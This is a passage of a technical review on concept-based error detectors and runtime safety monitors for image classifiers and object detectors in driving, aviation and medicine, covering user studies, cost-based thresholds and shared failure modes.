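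When the model mislabeled an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label ($p = 0.047$). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 83% with concepts and 81% without them. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are not visual, so the result may not carry over to images.

The sparrows are closer to the subject here, and the results are less encouraging:

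| Support | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the other two columns, because every participant saw eight birds that the model got right and two that it got wrong. Rounding makes each figure uncertain by four or five points. The figures suggest that the concepts made people more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. None of the differences on wrong predictions was statistically significant, so this is only a warning sign. But the job of a reviewer who receives a concept-based detector's output is to catch errors, and the higher overall accuracy is not evidence that the concepts help people do that.

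Editing may help. People changed a concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when it was right, so they mostly corrected real mistakes. Those who edited at least once reached 86% overall and 65% on the model's errors. But about a third of participants never edited anything, and those who did may have been more careful people. Bogani and colleagues doubt that greater care explains the whole result, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for emails.

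The study's setup also favoured the concepts, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand. They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. They found little earlier evidence, and report that the two closest studies had only 13 to 15 participants per condition.

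*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts an explanation as "misleading" if a person found it helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was correct. In a study with 32 people and 582 responses, this happened in 3.1% of responses for the concept model, a lower share than for two systems that explain product defects in free text. The share depends on how many predictions were wrong. If only 6% were, the 3.1% could mean that people accepted about half of the errors. A study of failure detection should report the share among wrong predictions separately.

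People may also fail to object when an explanation reveals a real defect. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated system that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the system in the same way. If all five had the same background, the system was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Participants should then have given lower ratings, but the average was 55.0 out of 100 with the same background and 53.6 with varied ones, not a significant difference. Forty people rated the two cases within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred varied ones. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the system would not work on other images.

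*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind with 33 people, found that participants also gave low ratings to harmless variation. When the images kept a person's position relative to the tracks but showed various actions, ratings were about as low as when every image showed the same wrong action. Both studies explained decisions with images, and a written concept such as "road" might be easier to recognise as irrelevant. But people who must infer the defect from a set of examples will probably need training or an explicit prompt.

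### Useful explanations that are not faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the classifier reached its label. By that standard, DECIDER's "thin whiskers" is unproven, and ORCA's "four wheels" is at best partly faithful. One could argue that such concepts can still be useful, because a reviewer has to decide whether the label is right and doesn't need to know how the classifier works. Someone who reads "four wheels" will look at the lower part of the object, find a hull and reject the label. The concept helps them catch the error even though the object doesn't have four wheels and the concept may have played no part in another classifier's mistake.

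This defence is reasonable for checking single images, but not for repairing the classifier. A builder who collects more photographs of whiskers will waste the effort if the lawn caused the error. The defence also doesn't show that the detector's concepts are better than a fixed checklist. The reviewer could check the same parts using a list of the usual parts of a car, which needs no vision-language model.

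An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same flagged images to four randomly assigned groups of reviewers:

| Group | What reviewers see with the image and its label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the flag |
| 2 | The flag and the detector's top five concepts |
| 3 | The flag and five random concepts of the predicted class |
| 4 | The flag and a fixed checklist for the predicted class |

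The images should include many correct predictions, because real detectors flag many of those too. The researchers would record how many wrong labels each group rejects, how many correct ones it rejects, how long it takes, and where reviewers click when asked for the decisive part of the image. If group 2 did better than groups 3 and 4, the detector's choice of concepts would be useful whether or not it was faithful. If groups 2, 3 and 4 did equally well, and better than group 1, any reminder to look at the parts would be enough to help reviewers.

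Researchers could also use a classifier with a planted shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They would then know the true cause of each error, so they could test whether faithful explanations work better than unfaithful ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference if the share of wrong labels rejected rose from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 350 judgements of wrong predictions per group. It would need more if each person judged several images, since one person's answers tend to be alike.

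## Using a detector in a safety-critical system

A detector can beat its baselines and still miss most errors. With ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.02% and an FPR95 of 69.19% for ORCA-B. At that accuracy, 6,302 of 10,000 images are labeled correctly and 3,698 incorrectly. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct labels accepts 5,987 of them, along with 2,559 incorrect ones, so accuracy among accepted labels rises only from 63% to 70%. Someone has to check the 1,454 flagged images, of which 1,139 are mislabeled.

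Most of these flags are justified because errors are common on ImageNet. The next table shows the same calculation for two other ViT-B/32 results and for an imaginary classifier that is wrong on 1% of images and has a detector with the same FPR95 as ORCA-B.

| Dataset and detector | Errors per 10,000 images | Flags | False alarms among flags | Error rate among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
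| EuroSAT, ORCA-R | 5,000 | 1,686 | 15% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet, ORCA-B | 3,698 | 1,454 | 22% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ORCA-R | 1,000 | 923 | 49% | 5.8% |
| Imaginary classifier | 100 | 526 | 94% | 0.7% |

In the last row, reviewers check 526 images to find 31 errors, and 69 errors get through. Even a detector that caught all 100 errors at this threshold would reject 5% of the correct labels, and 83% of its flags would be false alarms. A system with rare errors needs a threshold that accepts perhaps 99.5% of the correct labels, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many errors a detector catches at that threshold.

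### Costs and data for the threshold

Suppose a missed error costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and a label has a probability $p$ of being wrong. Flagging it is cheaper on average when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

This is the ideal detector of Granese and colleagues, with a threshold set by how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, the system should flag every label with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong.

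ORCA's scores are not probabilities of this kind, so a builder has to compare thresholds by the errors they prevent and the false alarms they cause. For the imaginary classifier, the threshold in the table prevents 31 errors and causes 495 false alarms. Using it is better than having no detector only if a missed error is more than 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. For ORCA-B on ImageNet, the same threshold is worthwhile even if a missed error is only a third as harmful as a false alarm.

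Some errors do more harm than others. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses a simulated car that brakes when its camera system detects a pedestrian in a critical region ahead. The evaluation separately counts the pedestrian detector's errors and the frames in which the car hits the pedestrian. A monitor could catch many errors but do little to prevent collisions if most of those errors were about people far from the car's path.

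Setting the threshold takes labelled images from the place of use, and many are needed when errors are rare. The imaginary classifier would make about ten errors on a thousand images, too few to estimate what share the detector catches. If a person checks $n$ accepted labels and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of fewer than one error per 1,000 accepted labels therefore takes about 3,000 checked labels with no errors, and a claim of fewer than one per 10,000 takes about 30,000.

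These numbers assume that the images are independent, but successive frames from a camera are not. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. They put all images of each runway in the same set, either training or validation, because images of the same runway are too similar to test anything new. Their 1,458 validation images show only five runways, so they are much weaker evidence than images of 1,458 different runways would be.

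### After a flag

A flag's usefulness depends on how the system or its operator responds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that stopping is not always safe, for instance when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. It also warns that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

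A driver can't spend a minute on each flag, as a person reviewing satellite images can. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) work through an example in which a car has stopped ahead. The tracking software loses the car after the object detector misses it in nine frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the rate they assume in their risk calculation, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. Nobody can use a list of concepts in that time, so the flag has to trigger an automatic response. The concepts can help only when engineers investigate afterwards.

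Responding automatically to a detected failure can introduce new errors. Ma, Peng and colleagues tried using confidence scores to decide which tumour outlines to correct. Raising the F1 score for failure detection by 20 points lowered the overlap between the outlines and the annotated tumours by 8 to 10 points, because the system also changed acceptable outlines. Their sparse-autoencoder detector avoids much of this problem by scoring small patches and deleting only those with a high failure score. Because it can only delete, it cannot add a tumour that the model missed.

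ORCA adds little computation if the classifier is already CLIP. On ImageNet, it compares the image vector with 25,000 stored text vectors of 512 numbers each. That takes about 13 million multiplications, far fewer than the image network itself needs. For any other classifier, the system has to run CLIP's image network as well.

In the published timings for the tumour detector, the segmentation model alone took 126 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. Ma, Peng and colleagues put the extra time in routine use at 3.7%, but this leaves out the decision trees that compute the failure score. With the full detector, the total is 177 milliseconds, about 40% more. A radiologist would not notice the extra 50 milliseconds, but a car that processes ten frames per second would lose half the time available for each frame.

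Reviewers' time can easily be the tighter limit. People in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues took a median of 17.4 seconds to check an image against eight concepts. At that speed, checking the 1,454 flags on ImageNet would take about seven hours. Checking the imaginary classifier's 526 flags would take about two and a half hours and find 31 errors.

### When the images change

A detector threshold set on last year's images may be wrong for this year's camera, season or patients. Labeling a new random sample of images tests whether the threshold still works. The sample should include accepted predictions, because reviewing only flagged ones misses the errors the detector let through. A reviewer who checks 300 accepted predictions and finds no errors can be fairly confident that their error rate is below 1%.

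Checks that don't need labels can run more often. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) make several altered copies of each image and compare the boxes that an object detector predicts on them. They propose a score based on how well the boxes agree, for monitoring and comparing detectors in use, where correct annotations are rarely available. A fall in agreement is a good reason to label some images. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the detector is working well, because its predictions can also agree when it misses the same pedestrian in every copy.

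Having a person correct the concepts is not a reliable fix. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), these corrections often require specialised medical knowledge when the images differ from the training data, and they do not improve performance consistently across datasets.

### Concept checks among other monitors

Engineers who build safety-critical systems usually combine several monitors. Dario and colleagues sort them into three types by the problem each is meant to catch:

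- Operating-condition monitors check whether the system is working in conditions it was designed for, often with other sensors. An aircraft could use its position and angle to check that it is on a normal approach.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors compare the image with the training data before the model processes it.
- Model-behaviour monitors look for signs of error in the model's internal activations or its output.

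ORCA is a model-behaviour monitor, as are MSP and many scores that other researchers call OOD detectors. A concept check cannot replace the other two types of monitor. For example, a classifier may label a runway correctly in weather the system is not approved for, and ORCA should raise no alarm because the label is correct.

To compare monitors, Dario and colleagues use three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplified form, each is a share of all images:

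$$\text{SG} = \frac{\text{errors flagged}}{n}, \qquad \text{RH} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n}, \qquad \text{AC} = \frac{\text{right predictions flagged}}{n}$$

SG is the safety gain, RH is the residual hazard, and AC is the availability cost. SG and RH always add up to the model's error rate.

The experiment used a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, and 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. A prediction counted as wrong if the model missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or detected a runway that wasn't there. The operating-condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with a permitted range. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edge detail, and flagged extreme values. The model-behaviour monitor recorded the ranges of activations behind correct detections in training and flagged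 activations outside those ranges. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

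Together, the monitors halve the residual hazard, but largely by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' 0.097. The separate gains of three random monitors would also nearly add up, so the fact that the three types' gains do so is weak support for Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the types complement each other. Only the model-behaviour monitor clearly does better than chance at picking out errors, which is encouraging for concept checks because they are of the same type. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

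When images were damaged with the strongest Gaussian noise, the runway model was wrong on 81.6% of them. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, which is safe but means the aircraft can't use the system. The model-behaviour monitor flagged only 6% of the errors, but 46% of the correct predictions. One likely reason it flagged so few errors is that it inspects the activations behind each detected box, and there is no box when the model misses the runway altogether.

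The same result shows that the flag rate can understate a rise in errors. The model's error rate had quadrupled, but the share of images that the model-behaviour monitor flagged rose only from 10.6% to 13.2%. The unfamiliar-input monitor also misses most errors under some conditions. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught about a sixth of them.

### A fuzzy-rule monitor for driving

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor whose rules people can read. Each rule links a typical set of driving conditions, such as weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast, to reliable or unreliable object detection. The rules are "fuzzy" because a scene can match a set of conditions only partly. For example, the rules mark the object detector as unreliable on a city street on a dark, clear night.

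They learned the rules from the behaviour of a YOLOv5 detector on 6,127 images from BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes, and found ten sets of conditions. Two were unreliable, so they excluded them from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. They then tested the monitor on images that met the remaining conditions, about 87% of another 2,626 images. The table gives safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order. In the middle column, any missed object counts as an error. In the last column, only a missed car in the region ahead counts.

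| Monitor | Any missed object | Missed car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 / 0.194 / 0.236 | 0.0015 / 0.0023 / 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 / 0.290 / 0.208 | 0.0022 / 0.0035 / 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.206 | 0.0011 / 0.0038 / 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 / 0.442 / 0.050 | 0.0048 / 0.0009 / 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 / 0.397 / 0.014 | 0 / 0.0050 / 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor has the lowest safety gain in both tests, although Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors do. Its strength is that it rarely interferes. For missed cars ahead, though, its safety gain was zero, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done as well on safety and interfered even less. Salvi and colleagues argue that the excluded conditions had already removed most of the potential for improvement. This is hard to accept for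 missed objects in general, since the detector still missed something in about 41% of the images. The test on cars ahead involves only about 11 dangerous images, too few to rank the monitors.

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor tested on the same images, but for missed objects the sums range from 0.396 to 0.475. The random monitor also appears to flag 51% of the errors and 39% of the correct predictions, when it should flag both at about the same rate on a sample of this size. These inconsistencies make small differences between the rows unreliable.

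Neither the runway study nor this one tests an ORCA-type detector. The fuzzy rules can express that a street is dark, but not that an object lacks wheels. Both studies show how to judge a monitor within a whole system, and a concept-based detector would need the same three measures.

### Concept checks on people, cars and tumours

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) come closer to a concept-based error flag in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, where they check object detectors against the rule that body parts belong to a person. They attach small models to one of the detector's internal layers and train them to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. If one of these models finds an arm where the detector has reported no person, the detector has probably missed someone.

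With one of the logics they tried, the alarm at each pixel is

$$M = a\,(1 - b)$$

where $a$ is the score for a body part and $b$ the score for a person. An arm with a score of 0.8 and a person score of 0.1 give an alarm of 0.72. If the detector has found the person with a score of 0.9, the alarm drops to 0.08. To judge a whole image, the monitor averages the alarms over small windows and takes the highest average.

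Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than images from a car's camera. For finding images with missed people, the AUROC was about 63% with Mask R-CNN, a large detector, and 70% with EfficientDet D1, a smaller one. They count 27.7% of the images as faulty. At that rate, flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.43, and the best version of the monitor reached 0.47 on Mask R-CNN. On EfficientDet, one threshold caught at least 98% of the errors with a precision of 60%, but other scores suggest that this detector made errors in more than half of the images. If so, flagging every image would be almost as precise. A stricter threshold is more promising because at least 95% of its flags were right, although it caught only about a tenth of the errors.

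The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch detections of people who aren't there. With Mask R-CNN, its AUROC was about 93%, but its best F1 score was only 0.25. Because 1.6% of the predicted people were false, even a good ranking produced many false alarms or missed many errors.

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks an object detector with a separate model. The system cuts out each object that the detector reports and gives the crop to a small concept bottleneck model, which looks for five parts of a person (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five parts of a car (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate), then predicts the class. If its class differs from the detector's, the system raises an alarm. The checker uses only the image and the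 detector's boxes, so it does not have to change whenever someone updates the detector.

Keser and colleagues report that the checker identified hallucinated objects in new driving data without retraining, and other false detections after training on a few examples. It cannot find a pedestrian whom the detector missed, because there is no crop to check. Its false alarms could also be dangerous. On clean test images, the version they recommend classified 87.4% of people correctly, so it would reject roughly one in eight correct detections of people. A false detection can make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end crash, but a car that ignored every rejected detection would sometimes ignore a real person. A safer response would be to keep the object and drive more cautiously until the next few frames show whether it is real.

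In medicine, the prostate study by Ma, Peng and colleagues is the most relevant test on unfamiliar data, although it concerns outlines rather than class labels. They trained on 1,200 scans from three Dutch centres and tested on another 158 without retraining. The detector ranked failures far better than confidence scores did, but its FPR95 was 64.4%. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 74.1%, about ten points above the 64.4% for an uninformative score. The detector also needs new sparse autoencoders for each type of cancer.

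### When the classifier and the checker fail together

ORCA takes its label and its concept scores from the same image vector. Anything that moves this vector can therefore change both at once. Suppose an attacker alters the pixels so that the vector $z$ shifts towards the text vector for "automobile":

$$z' = z + \alpha\, t_{\text{auto}}, \qquad z' \cdot t_k = z \cdot t_k + \alpha\,(t_{\text{auto}} \cdot t_k)$$

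Here $t_k$ is the text vector of concept $k$, and all text vectors have length 1. The shift raises every concept's score in proportion to its similarity to "automobile", even if the attacker doesn't know the concept list. If that similarity is 0.8 for "four wheels" and 0.6 for "hull", a shift of $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the first score by 0.08 and the second by 0.06. (Rescaling $z'$ to length 1 multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same.) ORCA multiplies similarities by 100, so "four wheels" gains two points on "hull", which could easily be enough to reorder the top concepts.

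Accidental damage such as blur has no target class. It may weaken the evidence for all classes equally and leave a mixture of concepts ranked highest. ORCA would then give the image a low score and correctly flag it. But the damage can also push images towards one class, and then the concepts will agree with the wrong label.

ORCA's weak results in the *FailSAE* comparison, which included attacked images, are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Concept patterns can still reveal some attacks, as the semantic heatmaps did after training on attacked examples. But a builder cannot assume that they will reveal a new kind of attack, or one designed to keep the concepts consistent.

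A concept checker with its own weights avoids this direct link, but damaged images can still cause it to make errors. Keser and colleagues tested their concept model with and without a filter that removes colour and lighting and keeps mainly edges. The table shows the share of test images classified correctly.

| Image condition | People, plain | People, with filter | Cars, plain | Cars, with filter |
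|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Changed brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

Under changed brightness, the plain checker would reject about two thirds of correctly detected people, while the filtered one would reject about one in seven. The filter loses only one or two points on clean images, so it seems worthwhile. Even with the filter, though, snow and noise would cause false alarms on a third of the people. The plain model's accuracy on people stays between 33% and 35.3% for all nine kinds of damage tested, including mild compression. Such different changes are unlikely to be equally difficult, so the way the model processed altered images may partly explain the similar results.

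Two separate models can also share a weakness because they receive the same image. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of images in clear weather and 50% in fog, their errors are independent within each kind of weather, and 1% of images show fog. Each model is then wrong on about 1.5% of all images. Both fail on about 26 images in 10,000, nearly all of them in fog, compared with about 2 in 10,000 if their errors were independent overall. The survey of physical AI systems notes that backup hardware components may likewise share software, calibration or a power supply.

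Using a different sensor removes more of the overlap. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) calculates the radar reflections that a vehicle should produce, given the position, size and heading that an AI system predicts for it. It then compares them with the measured reflections using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Darkness or a sticker on the car might cause errors in a camera-based system without affecting the radar. But radar reflections are much better evidence of an object's position and size than of fine differences in appearance, so they could support a concept check on a road but would not help distinguish a harmless mole from a melanoma.
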